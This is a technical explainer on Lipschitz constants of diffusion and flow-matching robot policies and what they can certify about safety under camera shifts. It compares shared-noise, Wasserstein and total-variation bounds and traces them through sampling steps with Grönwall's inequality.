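# Lipschitz bounds on generative robot policies and what they can certify about safety

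## Generative robot policies and Lipschitz constants

A generative robot policy is a controller that learns a model of demonstrated behaviour and samples actions from it, given the robot's sensor readings. Most use diffusion or flow matching, which are also used to generate images from text. A Lipschitz bound on a policy limits how much its action can change when its input changes by a given amount. This matters for safety because sensors drift after training and a robot carries out whatever its policy outputs.

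A robot arm has to put a black bowl in the bottom drawer of a cabinet and close the drawer, using images from a fixed camera. If the camera's mount warms up and the camera shifts by a millimetre, the image changes slightly even though nothing else has moved. The policy then receives a different input and sends the arm a different command. How large can the change in the command be?

In *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured in simulation how much a policy's output changes when the camera moves slightly and the robot and scene stay the same. They shifted the camera by up to 1 mm along each axis and rotated it by up to 1° about each axis. Each output is a block of 70 numbers, with seven coordinates for each of ten time steps, and one of the seven controls the gripper. For each of 200 starting positions,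 they drew one camera movement at random and recorded the largest change in any non-gripper entry over 16 moments of the task. With ordinary training, the second-largest of the 200 values was 0.191 in the median of three training runs (the others gave 0.181 and 0.231), in the units of the robot's commands, not metres. By a standard statistical argument, the largest change for a new starting position and a new random camera movement stays under that value with at least 99% probability.

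That answers the question only for shifts drawn at random from the same small box. A shift not among the 200 draws could still move the command much further. The measurement also left out the gripper, which could open at the wrong moment.

Larger camera shifts lower task success. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the policy π0.5 on recordings from one camera position. It completed 91.1% of its tasks with the camera in that position, but 16.8% on a benchmark that moves the camera closer, further away or around the scene, or changes its orientation. They masked the camera on the robot's wrist, so the policy had no second view. In *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), another simulated benchmark, the X-VLA policy fell from 68.2% to 36.0% when the camera started out displaced by a quarter of the benchmark's full amount.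 However, a failed task can be harmless, and a success rate doesn't measure how much the action changed.

### How a diffusion or flow-matching policy makes an action

The policy takes an observation $o$, which consists of camera images, the robot's readings of its own joints and, in many systems, an instruction in words. It outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions. Given the observation, a neural network turns random numbers into these actions over several passes.

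Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, set out the flow-matching version compactly. Training takes a demonstrated chunk $a$ and a random Gaussian vector $z$ of the same shape, the latent noise, and mixes them:

$$I_t = t\,a + (1-t)\,z, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

At $t=0$ the mixture $I_t$ is pure noise $z$, and at $t=1$ it is the demonstrated action $a$. The network receives the mixture, the time $t$ and the observation $o$, and is trained to make its output $b_t(I_t \mid o)$ match $a - z$, the velocity of the mixture. Suppose in one coordinate the demonstrator commanded 2 and the noise was −1. Halfway along, the mixture is 0.5 and the target velocity is 3. Many pairs of noise and action pass through the same point with different velocities, and because training minimises a squared error, the network learns to output their average.

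At run time there is no demonstration to mix in. The sampler draws a fresh $z$ and follows the learned velocities in $K$ short steps:

$$x_0 = z, \qquad x_{k+1} = x_k + \tfrac{1}{K}\, b_{k/K}(x_k \mid o), \qquad k = 0, \dots, K-1.$$

The final $x_K$ is the action chunk. In the one-coordinate example, if that demonstration were all the data, each of nine steps would add 1/3, moving the value from −1 to 2. Pan and colleagues use nine steps in most of their experiments, and the policy π0 uses ten, according to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026). The computer runs all of these sampling steps before the arm moves, and they are separate from the control steps at which the robot executes the chunk. *VoxelSBFL* (2026), a paper on predicting failures of such policies, also distinguishes the two.

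A diffusion policy also turns noise into an action. Its network learns to remove noise from a corrupted action, and the sampler starts with pure noise and removes it over several passes. Some diffusion samplers add a little fresh noise at each pass. Soh and Lim (2026) handle this in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* by treating all the noise in one query, both the initial noise and any added later, as a single long latent vector.

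With that convention, the policy is an ordinary function, $a = \pi(z, o)$, so the same noise and observation always give the same action. The rest of this section depends on this, because a Lipschitz constant is a property of functions. The policy in the camera experiment is simpler. It starts its flow from an encoding of the image instead of random noise and takes a single step, so the whole 0.191 comes from the camera.

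Action heads of this kind are now common in vision-language-action (VLA) models, large networks that map images and instructions to robot motion. *VoxelSBFL* lists π0, from the start-up Physical Intelligence, and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, N1.6 and N1.7 as flow-matching systems, and Soh and Lim add π0.5 and the earlier GR00T N1. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) introduced the model of that name in April 2026. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the model has an 860-million-parameter "action expert" that generates the motions alongside a four-billion-parameter language model. Alex Knowledge Base's *π0.7*, a set of personal notes on the paper and so weaker evidence, reports that the model uses flow matching with a chunk length of 50 steps. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside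 users, who can fine-tune them for their own robots, and presumably for cameras that the developer has never tested.

Some VLA models instead generate actions one discrete token at a time, as a language model generates text. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) keeps the flow but starts it from the robot's recently executed actions rather than Gaussian noise.

### The Lipschitz constant

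A function $f$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if, for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$\| f(x) - f(x') \| \;\le\; L\, \| x - x' \|.$$

The Lipschitz constant of $f$ is the smallest $L$ that works, or equivalently the largest ratio of output change to input change (strictly, the supremum). Luo (2025) characterises it as worst-case sensitivity in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*. Rudolf Lipschitz, a nineteenth-century mathematician at Bonn, used the condition to establish when a differential equation has exactly one solution (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*). This applies to flow matching because, in the limit of infinitely many steps, the sampler solves a differential equation, and Lipschitz's condition ensures that one noise vector leads to one action.

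A generative policy takes an observation and noise as inputs and has a Lipschitz constant for each. $L_o$ limits how far the action moves when the observation changes and the noise is fixed, and $L_z$ does the same for changes in the noise with the observation fixed. Comparing the whole spread of possible actions under two observations requires a distance between distributions. For the camera on its loose mount, the relevant constant is $L_o$. If it were proved that no entry of the command can change by more than 0.3 units per millimetre of shift, then a 1 mm shift could change no entry by more than 0.3 units, even in untested cases.

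Measurements give a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant from camera position to command. If the size of a camera shift is its largest coordinate, with one degree counting as much as one millimetre, every shift in the experiment has size at most 1. One shift changed the command by 0.191, so the ratio of command change to shift size, and therefore the Lipschitz constant, is at least 0.191. More trials can raise this lower bound but cannot establish an upper bound.

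The definition above covers all inputs, which makes $L$ a global constant. A local constant covers only pairs of inputs inside a stated region. For example, the function $f(x) = x^2$ has a constant of 2 on the interval from −1 to 1 and 20 on the interval from −10 to 10, but it has no finite constant over the whole number line because the curve keeps getting steeper. Brau and colleagues point out that attention, the central operation of the transformer networks in many of these action heads, also has no finite global constant in its standard form, because it multiplies the input by weights that themselves depend on the input. A bound for a policy built from standard attention therefore has to be local unless something else in the network keeps the inputs to attention within limits. Soh and Lim use a local constant for the noise. They assume a constant $L$ only on a ball that contains most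 Gaussian draws, and account separately for the probability of landing outside it. A guarantee based on a local constant does not apply once an input leaves the region.

The Lipschitz constant also depends on how one measures the size of a change. Suppose a toy policy reads two sensors and commands $a = o_1 + o_2$. If the size of an input change is the larger of the two sensor changes, then both sensors can change by 1 and the action changes by 2, so $L = 2$. With Euclidean length, the worst case is an equal change in both sensors, and $L = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. With the sum of the two sensor changes, $L = 1$. Changing units can have a larger effect. If the sensors switch from millimetres to metres and the action keeps its units, each of these constants grows by a factor of 1,000. The choice of measure also matters for outputs. A change of 0.191 in all 60 non-gripper entries of the command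 block has size 0.191 when measured by the largest entry, and about 1.48 when measured by Euclidean length.

Pan and colleagues estimated the sensitivity of their policies by nudging the simulated robot into nearby states and dividing the change in action by the change in observation. For flow policies, the results range from 0.20 on Push-T, a task of pushing a T-shaped block, to 12.43 on a kitchen task. On Push-T, the sensitivity is 0.20 when the policy works from images and 0.45 when it works from numerical coordinates. These two figures do not show that the image policy is steadier, because one is measured per unit of change in the image and the other per unit of change in the coordinates. They are also averages over 100 states, whereas a Lipschitz constant is a maximum. Applying a constant stated per unit of pixel change to a millimetre of camera movement also requires working out how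 much that movement changes the pixels.

### From a constant to a certificate

The standard way to get a guarantee out of a Lipschitz constant comes from image classifiers. A classifier computes a score for each possible label and answers with the highest. Write $F_y(x)$ for the winning score at input $x$ and $F_j(x)$ for the others. The gap between the winner and the runner-up is the margin. If the vector of scores has Lipschitz constant $L$ with size measured in the $p$-norm on both sides, then the answer stays the same for every input within the radius

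$$r(x) = \frac{F_y(x) - \max_{j \ne y} F_j(x)}{2^{1/q}\, L}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

Moving the input by $\varepsilon$ moves the score vector by at most $L\varepsilon$. In the worst case, this lowers the highest score and raises the second highest, which reduces the margin between them by at most $2^{1/q} L \varepsilon$. If this reduction is less than the original margin, the highest-scoring option stays the same. The factor $2^{1/q}$ is $\sqrt{2}$ for Euclidean distance and 2 when distance is the largest change in any coordinate. With scores of 5 and 3, a constant of 10 and Euclidean distance, the radius is $2 / (10\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.14$.

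Brau and colleagues call such a radius a certificate, and computing it takes one run of the network once $L$ is known. Finding a usable $L$ is harder. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid one, but it is usually far too large, so much of their tutorial concerns networks whose layers are constrained to have small constants. They also give an example showing that a large margin alone does not guarantee robustness. On one small photograph, an ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. Any valid constant for that network must therefore exceed roughly 100 (10.2 divided by $0.07\sqrt{2}$). A network built to have constant 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same photograph.

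The argument does not carry over directly to robot actions. A classifier's answer is discrete, so it can stay exactly the same while the scores underneath it move, and the margin measures how much movement is free. A robot command is the moving quantity itself. Unless the policy ignores its input, there is no radius, however small, within which the command is sure not to change at all. (The gripper is the exception. Huang, Zhang and colleagues describe its command as a near-discrete switch, and a switch with a threshold could have a margin of the classifier's sort.) The informal definition of robustness in *Lipschitz Thinking* leaves room for this: a model is also robust if small perturbations leave its outcome "perturbed within a certain tolerance." For a policy, somebody has to supply that tolerance. If the command may deviate by up to $\tau$ before something bad happens, then a constant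 $L_o$ covers input changes up to

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\tau}{L_o}.$$

The largest camera shift that a Lipschitz bound can certify as safe is the tolerance for error in the robot's motion divided by the policy's constant. That tolerance depends on the drawer, the bowl, the arm and any person standing nearby. Suppose the gripper passes the edge of the drawer with 5 mm to spare, the policy has a proven limit of 2 mm of commanded motion per millimetre of camera shift, and the arm goes exactly where the command sends it. Shifts of less than 2.5 mm are then harmless. If the same policy, with the same constant, later slides a peg into a hole with 0.1 mm of clearance, it can tolerate a shift of only 0.05 mm. A Lipschitz bound without a tolerance is therefore not a safety claim, and a single tolerance for a whole task will often be too loose at some moments and too strict at others.

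### Robust, certifiable and correct

Brau and colleagues distinguish robustness from certifiability. A model is robust if small input changes leave its output within tolerance, and certifiable if a computation on the model can establish this. Neither property guarantees the other. Heavy training on distorted images may produce a robust model whose robustness can't be proved. In the camera-shift study with π0.5, for example, training on pairs of views of the same scene raised success on moved cameras from 16.8% to 87.2% but gave no proved limit on the action. Conversely, a linear controller that multiplies its sensor readings by a fixed matrix has a Lipschitz constant that can be computed exactly. If the constant is 1,000, the certificate is valid but has almost no practical value, because it allows the action to change by up to 1,000 times as much as the readings.

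A stable output can also be wrong. The certificate compares the output only with outputs at nearby inputs, not with the right answer. If a classifier is confidently wrong, its certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Researchers handle this for classifiers by counting a test image only when the answer is both correct and stable, which they can do because test images have labels. The closest equivalent for a robot is a check on whether an action respects physical constraints when the robot carries it out. Soh and Lim define such a check for their analysis and call an action that fails it an "action hallucination", but their idealised check uses the true state of the world, which a deployed robot cannot access.

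Training can easily lower a policy's Lipschitz constant, even unintentionally, by making the policy worse at its task. A policy that outputs the same command whatever the camera shows has a Lipschitz constant of zero and cannot do the task. Huang, Zhang and colleagues guard against this in their main comparison by accepting a policy only if it completes at least 85% of its trials, both with the camera in place and with it moved. Their wider test on ten tasks, with one training run each, shows why this check is needed. It compared training on distorted images alone with a method that also penalises the computed spread of possible actions. On the task of putting a soup tin and a box of cream cheese in a basket, the penalty cut the 99% limit on action change about fivefold, from 0.430 to 0.084, but success with the camera in place fell from 78% to 48%.

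A small constant can also work against safety when the original command is bad. Suppose the policy sends the gripper to a point 10 mm inside the cabinet wall when the camera is correctly placed. If the commanded point can move at most 2 mm per millimetre of camera shift, as before, it stays inside the wall for every shift of less than 5 mm.

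## What it means for a policy's actions to move

When a camera shifts, a deterministic controller's action moves by the distance between its commands before and after the shift. A generative policy samples a new action at every query, so its actions vary even when the camera is still. Any measure of the shift's effect has to separate it from this ordinary variation. Different ways of doing so can give results from a few millimetres to the full width of the robot's path for the same policy and shift.

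Suppose a mobile robot has to pass a post, and its demonstrators sometimes went right and sometimes left. The action $a$ is a sideways offset in metres. A toy policy reads one sensor value $o$, draws its latent noise $z$ from a standard normal distribution and outputs

$$a = \pi(z, o) = \begin{cases} +0.1 & \text{if } z > o, \\ -0.1 & \text{if } z \le o. \end{cases}$$

At $o = 0$ the robot goes right half the time. When the sensor reading drifts to $o' = 0.1$, the 3.98% of draws with $z$ between 0 and 0.1 now send the robot left instead of right, a jump of 200 mm. The other 96% leave the action unchanged.

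### Four measures of movement

The shared-noise comparison holds $z$ fixed, runs the policy on both observations and takes the distance between the two actions. $L_o$ limits the largest such distance over all $z$, per unit of change in the observation. In the example the largest distance is 200 mm, however small the drift. A drift of 0.001 moves the action by 200 mm for a few draws of $z$, which is a ratio of 200 metres per unit. The policy's shared-noise constant is infinite because this ratio grows without limit as the drift shrinks.

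A real robot never makes this comparison, because it draws its noise once and sees one observation. The comparison uses the same noise for both queries so that only the drift can make the actions differ. If the two queries used independent noise, the toy policy's actions would differ by 200 mm about half the time, with or without drift.

The Wasserstein distance drops the noise and compares the two distributions of actions. It is the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other:

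$$W_1(P, P') = \inf\, \mathbb{E}\,\|A - A'\|,$$

where the infimum runs over every way of drawing a pair $(A, A')$ such that $A$ has distribution $P$ and $A'$ has distribution $P'$. Such a pairing is called a coupling. In the example, 3.98% of the probability travels 200 mm, so the distance is about 8 mm. It shrinks with the drift, and it never exceeds about 80 mm per unit of drift. By this measure the same policy has a small, finite Lipschitz constant.

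Total variation is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions assign to any event. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) also lists an equivalent definition, the smallest probability that the two actions differ over all ways of drawing them jointly (couplings). Here it is 3.98%. Total variation has no unit of length, and a jump of 2 mm would give the same figure as a jump of 200 mm.

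The change in the mean action is the simplest of the four to estimate. The toy policy's average offset moves from 0 to −8 mm. Both averages point straight into the post, where the policy never steers. *Conditional Generative Models are Provably Robust* (Altekrüger, Hagemann and Steidl, 2023) gives a similar example for models that reconstruct an unknown quantity from a noisy measurement, where the average reconstruction can be a value that the quantity never takes. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a traffic example in which an oncoming car will either turn across the junction at once or wait, but an averaged forecast predicts neither.

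The table compares the toy policy with four others. In each row the policy changes in a different way when its observation shifts.

| What the shift does | Largest shared-noise distance | Wasserstein distance | Total variation | Change in mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% of draws switch from right to left | 200 mm | 8 mm | 4% | 8 mm |
| Every draw moves 1 mm; the actions have a Gaussian spread of 10 mm | 1 mm | 1 mm | 4% | 1 mm |
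| Every draw moves 1 mm; the actions have no spread | 1 mm | 1 mm | 100% | 1 mm |
| The robot always went straight on, and now goes right or left equally often | 100 mm | 100 mm | 100% | 0 mm |
| The robot goes right or left equally often, and every draw switches sides | 200 mm | 0 mm | 0% | 0 mm |

### Which bounds imply which

Write $\delta$ for the size of the change in the observation. For any policy,

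$$\|\mathbb{E}A - \mathbb{E}A'\| \;\le\; W_1 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_z\|\pi(z,o) - \pi(z,o')\| \;\le\; \sup_z \|\pi(z,o) - \pi(z,o')\| \;\le\; L_o\,\delta.$$

The first inequality holds because, under any coupling, the length of the average difference is at most the average length of the differences. The second holds because the Wasserstein distance is an infimum over couplings, and sharing the noise is one of them. If a generator's output changes at a rate of at most $L$ in the observation for every possible $z$, then the Wasserstein distance between its output distributions is at most $L\delta$. Altekrüger and colleagues prove this bound from an equivalent definition of the distance, the largest difference between the two distributions' average values of any function with Lipschitz constant 1.

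A smooth network may not meet their condition "for every possible $z$", because a Gaussian draw can be arbitrarily large and the network may become steeper and steeper as $z$ grows. Smoothness alone guarantees a Lipschitz constant only on a ball of noise vectors. Altekrüger and colleagues show that their result still holds with a small added term for draws outside the ball.

None of these inequalities holds in reverse. The mean can stay the same while every action changes, as when the robot stops going straight on. In the first row, the Wasserstein distance is 8 mm despite a 200 mm jump. The last row shows a weakness of the shared-noise comparison. It gives 200 mm because the network has changed which noise leads to which side, but the two distributions are identical, so no observer of the robot's behaviour could detect the shift.

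The Wasserstein distance of infinite order, $W_\infty$, avoids that weakness. It is the largest distance between paired actions, ignoring cases of probability zero, under the coupling that makes this largest distance as small as possible. It is at most $L_o\delta$, and in the last row it is zero. *Transfer Reinforcement Learning across Homotopy Classes* (2021) uses it to show that when the policy and its environment are both continuous in this sense, a gradual change in the policy's parameters deforms its random trajectories gradually. But computing $W_\infty$ requires a search over couplings, while a shared-noise bound follows from the network's Lipschitz constant.

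Total variation fits into this chain only when actions are bounded. If all actions lie within a region of diameter $D$, then $W_1 \le D \cdot \mathrm{TV}$, as Gibbs and Su prove, and the toy policy attains equality with $D$ = 200 mm. Robot commands have limits, so some finite $D$ always exists. Without limits, the inequality fails. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) gives the example of a random variable that equals $n$ with probability $1/n$ and zero otherwise. As $n$ grows, its total variation distance from a constant zero vanishes, but its Wasserstein distance stays at 1.

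A small change in a policy's action can still produce a large total variation distance. If a deterministic policy's command moves by a thousandth of a millimetre, the total variation distance between the old and new action distributions is 100%. For this reason, *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses total variation for policies that choose at random among discrete actions, but uses the distance between actions for deterministic policies, where it equals the Wasserstein distance. A published "Lipschitz constant of the policy" therefore has no definite meaning unless the paper specifies which distance it uses.

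### From movement to the probability of an unsafe action

Let $U$ be the set of unsafe actions at the current moment, and suppose the shared-noise bound holds for every $z$. If a draw gives an unsafe action after the shift, then the same draw gave an action within $L_o\delta$ of $U$ before it. Hence

$$P(A' \in U) \;\le\; P\big(\mathrm{dist}(A, U) \le L_o\,\delta\big).$$

The right-hand side concerns only the policy with its camera in place, so an engineer can estimate it by sampling before any shift happens. Although the proof pairs noise draws, the result compares two probabilities and holds however the robot draws its noise in use.

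Suppose the gripper passes the edge of a drawer with at least 5 mm to spare for every noise sample, and the commanded motion provably changes by at most 2 mm per millimetre of camera shift. A 1 mm shift then leaves the probability of hitting the edge at zero. If 0.3% of the original samples instead came within 2 mm of the edge, the probability after the shift is at most 0.3%. When the limit holds only for noise vectors of length up to $R$, the bound must also include the probability of sampling a longer vector. For a chunk of 70 numbers, about 0.1% of Gaussian noise vectors are longer than 10.6.

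A Wasserstein bound of $w$ gives much less. Choose any distance $r > 0$ and a coupling whose average distance is $w$. An unsafe $A'$ then requires either that $A$ was already within $r$ of $U$ or that the pair lies more than $r$ apart. Markov's inequality, which says that a non-negative quantity with average $w$ exceeds $r$ with probability at most $w/r$, covers the second case:

$$P(A' \in U) \;\le\; P\big(\mathrm{dist}(A, U) \le r\big) + \frac{w}{r}.$$

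Gibbs and Su use the same step to relate the Wasserstein distance to other metrics. For the drawer, the clearance is 5 mm, so $r$ can be just under 5 mm, and a Wasserstein distance of 2 mm gives a bound of 2/5, or 40%, on the probability of a collision. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would require a Wasserstein distance of 0.005 mm. No tighter bound holds for every policy, since one that leaves 60% of its draws unchanged and moves the other 40% by 5 mm has a Wasserstein distance of exactly 2 mm. For a particular policy the inequality may still be loose, as Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2023) note of their own use of Markov's inequality in *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*.

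The loss comes from using an average to bound the probability of a rare event. Wasserstein distance works well for costs that change gradually with the action. If a cost rises by at most $K$ per millimetre, its average changes by at most $Kw$. *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (2022) relies on such a property to bound how much total reward an imitating policy loses relative to its expert. The cost of a collision, however, jumps at the edge of the drawer.

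Higher-order Wasserstein distances lie between these two cases. The distance of order $p$ replaces the average of $\|A - A'\|$ with the $p$-th root of the average of its $p$-th power, which gives large jumps more weight. The second term of the bound becomes $(w_p/r)^p$, so a second-order distance of 2 mm would reduce this term for the drawer from 40% to 16%. For the toy policy, the distance is 8 mm at order 1, 40 mm at order 2 and 145 mm at order 10, and it approaches 200 mm as the order increases. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) reviews how the orders relate to each other and to other metrics.

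Total variation gives the simplest inequality, straight from its definition:

$$P(A' \in U) \;\le\; P(A \in U) + \mathrm{TV}.$$

Continuity in total variation needs no safety margin. Block and colleagues base their theory of imitation on it because it lets a policy near a fork shift probability gradually from one side to the other without averaging the two paths. They argue that Wasserstein continuity is unlikely to suffice for their guarantee. Their policies output short sequences of feedback controllers that steer the robot back towards a demonstrated path, and the total variation continuity applies to those controllers. They warn that the same property applied to raw commands can let a robot switch sides and run into the obstacle.

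Total variation has two drawbacks for safety claims. If a policy's actions have almost no spread, shifting them by a harmless millimetre can raise the total variation to 100%. Small values also add up over a task. Wu and colleagues bound the reward that a randomised policy can lose when its readings are wrong at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, so that each step's reward counts 1% less than the one before, the bound is 10,000 times the total variation times the largest reward per step. The robot can collect at most 100 times the largest reward per step, so the bound is uninformative when the total variation is above 1%. The toy policy's total variation is 4%.

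A mean-action bound gives no inequality of this kind. Suppose a second robot always drives straight through a gap between two posts before the shift, but afterward heads for the left post half the time and the right post the other half. The probability of a collision rises from 0 to 1 while the mean stays the same, so knowing the original distribution and the change in the mean is not enough to bound that probability. The average action can also be unsafe when every actual action is safe, as in the first example, where only the average hits the post.

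Even the useful inequalities give cautious bounds in the first example. Suppose the post covers offsets within 50 mm of the centre. Every action is then safe both before and after the drift, but the total variation bound still allows a 4% chance of hitting the post, the Wasserstein bound allows 16% (8 mm divided by the 50 mm of clearance), and the uniform shared-noise bound gives no limit below 100%. These bounds cannot distinguish a switch between two safe options from a switch into an unsafe one unless the analysis also checks where the sampled actions land.

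There is a weaker form of the shared-noise bound that tolerates a few such jumps. If all but a fraction $\eta$ of the draws move by at most $m$, then

$$P(A' \in U) \;\le\; P\big(\mathrm{dist}(A, U) \le m\big) + \eta.$$

For the toy policy, $m = 0$ and $\eta$ is 3.98%, which recovers the 4%. The Lévy–Prokhorov distance sets $m$ and $\eta$ equal. It is essentially the smallest $d$ for which some coupling keeps all but a fraction $d$ of the pairs within distance $d$. It never exceeds total variation, but it gives no general upper bound on total variation, as *On the geometry of weak convergence without total variation convergence* (2026) points out. Because it equates a length with a probability, its value depends on whether one measures actions in metres or millimetres. Stating $m$ and $\eta$ separately makes a safety claim clearer.

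### Samplers that add noise at every step

Block and colleagues analyse a diffusion sampler that adds fresh Gaussian noise on each pass, with steps of the general form

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + g_k(x_k, o) + s_k\,\xi_k,$$

where $g_k$ is the network's correction and $\xi_k$ is new noise of strength $s_k$. With all the noise counted as latent, $z = (x_0, \xi_0, \dots, \xi_{K-1})$, and a shared-noise comparison has to hold the whole list fixed. Sharing only the starting noise would mix ordinary randomness back in. If the last pass adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 mm, two runs on the same observation would differ by noise with a standard deviation of about 7 mm.

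Once both runs share the full list, the added noise cancels. Subtracting one run from the other gives

$$x_{k+1} - x'_{k+1} = x_k - x'_k + g_k(x_k, o) - g_k(x'_k, o'),$$

with no $\xi_k$ in it. The injected noise still affects where the network gets evaluated, but adds nothing directly to the gap. This requires the noise strength to be the same for both observations, and a sampler that set $s_k$ from the camera image would need a further term.

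If the Lipschitz constant is local, a longer latent vector means the bound on the network has to hold over a larger region. For a chunk of 70 numbers, ten passes with fresh noise lengthen the latent vector from 70 numbers to 770, and the radius of the ball that contains 99.9% of draws grows from 10.6 to about 30. The bound has to cover that ball or some other set with the same probability.

$L_o$ depends on the sampler as well as the trained network. The same network can be used with a sampler that adds noise and with one that doesn't. If the two samplers produce nearly the same distribution of actions, their Wasserstein distances under a shift will be nearly equal, but their shared-noise constants can still differ because they use noise differently.

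### What L_o and L_z each answer

$L_o$ bounds how much a camera shift can change the action, and $L_z$ bounds how much the noise draw can change it. The policy $a = z$ ignores its sensor, so it has $L_o = 0$ and $L_z = 1$, while $a = o$ ignores its noise and has $L_o = 1$ and $L_z = 0$. Camera shifts have no effect on the first policy, but it may still hit the post on half its draws.

A robot that queries its policy again a moment later draws new noise and sees a new image, so both constants enter:

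$$\|\pi(z,o) - \pi(z',o')\| \;\le\; L_z\,\|z - z'\| + L_o\,\delta.$$

A small $L_o$ alone doesn't make successive chunks agree when each is generated from fresh noise. Two independent Gaussian vectors of 70 numbers typically lie about 11.8 apart. If $L_z$ is 1 mm per unit of noise and $L_o$ is 2 mm per millimetre, the bound allows successive chunks to differ by about 14 mm after a 1 mm camera shift, with about 12 mm from the noise and 2 mm from the shift.

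$L_z$ also limits the spread of actions around their mean. By a standard result for Gaussian noise, an action coordinate with constant $L_z$ exceeds its mean by more than $t$ with probability at most $\exp(-t^2 / 2L_z^2)$. With the same constants, suppose the gripper's mean path clears the drawer by 5 mm and the camera shifts by 1 mm. The mean moves by at most 2 mm, leaving 3 mm of clearance, so the probability of reaching the edge is at most $e^{-4.5}$, or about 1.1%. A bound on the mean action is therefore useful when combined with a bound on $L_z$ that also holds at the shifted observation.

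This works only for policies whose actions cluster around one mean. The toy policy jumps at $z = o$, so its $L_z$ is infinite as well. Soh and Lim model flow-matching heads and diffusion heads as continuous in their noise, so a trained network would have a steep ramp there instead of a jump. If the ramp runs from −0.1 to +0.1 m as $z$ goes from $o - 0.01$ to $o + 0.01$, both constants are 10 metres per unit. They are finite, but for a drift of 0.1 the shared-noise bound is 1 metre, five times the distance between the two paths. Because the policy is now continuous, about 0.4% of draws fall on the part of the ramp that leads into the post. Soh and Lim use $L_z$ to bound this fraction from below.

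## Carrying a bound through the sampling steps

$L_o$ and $L_z$ describe the whole policy, but the sampler calls the network several times to produce one action. A shift in the observation changes the network's output at every sampling step. From the second step on, the partly formed action fed to the network is also slightly different, which changes the output further. A bound on the policy therefore needs two Lipschitz constants of the network, $\ell_o$ for the observation and $\ell_x$ for the partly formed action, and a rule for how the changes accumulate.

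### Grönwall's inequality

In the limit of infinitely many steps, a flow policy starts at $x(0) = z$, follows $dx/dt = v(x,t,o)$ and outputs $x(1)$. Run it twice from the same noise, with two observations that differ by at most $\delta$, and let $\Delta(t)$ be the distance between the two partly formed actions. Their velocities differ by at most $\ell_x \Delta$ because the actions differ, plus at most $\ell_o \delta$ because the observations differ. The distance cannot grow faster than that:

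$$\frac{d\Delta}{dt} \;\le\; \ell_x\,\Delta + \ell_o\,\delta, \qquad \Delta(0) = 0.$$

Grönwall's inequality converts this limit on the rate of growth into a limit on the distance itself:

$$\|a - a'\| \;\le\; \ell_o\,\delta\;\frac{e^{\ell_x} - 1}{\ell_x}.$$

Dividing by $\delta$ gives a bound on $L_o$. The same argument with one observation and two noise vectors gives $L_z \le e^{\ell_x}$.

If $\ell_x = 5$, $\ell_o = 2$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the shift directly changes the velocity by at most 0.02, but the bound on the action is 0.59, almost 30 times as much. For a robot whose commands run from −1 to 1, this bound is about 30% of the range.

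A real sampler takes $K$ Euler steps of length $1/K$. Each step multiplies the existing distance by at most $1 + \ell_x/K$ and adds at most $\ell_o\delta/K$, so

$$\|a - a'\| \;\le\; \ell_o\,\delta\;\frac{(1 + \ell_x/K)^K - 1}{\ell_x}.$$

With ten steps, the bound is 0.23. The Euler formula always gives a smaller bound than the continuous formula, and it is the one that applies to the program on the robot.

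| Sampling steps | Bound on the action change | Bound on $L_z$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 0.045 | 12.3 |
| 4 | 0.099 | 25.6 |
| 10 | 0.227 | 57.7 |
| 100 | 0.522 | 131.5 |
| Continuous limit | 0.590 | 148.4 |

These bounds are the tightest that $\ell_x$ and $\ell_o$ alone allow, because the one-dimensional field $v = 5x + 2o$ attains every number in the table. If the constants are local, they must hold everywhere the two runs go, including at every partly formed action.

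The inequality also covers errors in the network. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Compose Your Policies!*, average the outputs of two trained robot policies at every sampling step and use a Grönwall-type bound to relate the error in the average to the error in the final action. The factor in their bound also grows exponentially with the Lipschitz constants. If the sampler's combined constant is 5 and an error in the network's output changes the velocity by the same amount, the factor is about 47. They correctly conclude that a smaller error at each step gives a smaller bound on the action error. But with a factor of 47 the bound may be far above the actual error, and a smaller bound doesn't guarantee a better action.

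*Statistical Inference via Generative Models* (Eguchi, 2026), a statistics book, tests how limiting $\ell_x$ affects a flow. Eguchi trained two flow-matching models on data containing outliers, one in the ordinary way and the other with spectral normalisation, which limits how far each layer can stretch its input. He then nudged the starting noise and divided the change in the final output by the size of the nudge. With ordinary training, this ratio exceeded 4 in some places near the outliers, but with normalisation it stayed low everywhere. A ratio of 4 requires an $\ell_x$ of at least $\ln 4 \approx 1.4$ at some point in the flow. The experiment didn't involve robots, and it measured sensitivity only to the starting noise, so it is evidence about $L_z$ and not $L_o$.

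By the same inequality, limiting $\ell_x$ also limits how much sampling can shrink the spread of the initial noise. Two trajectories with the same observation can approach each other at a rate of at most $\ell_x$, so their final distance is at least $e^{-\ell_x}$ times the initial one. With $\ell_x = 1$, at least 37% of the noise's spread remains in the action. A task with only one correct action for each observation needs less spread than that, and therefore a larger $\ell_x$.

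### Whether trajectories separate or approach

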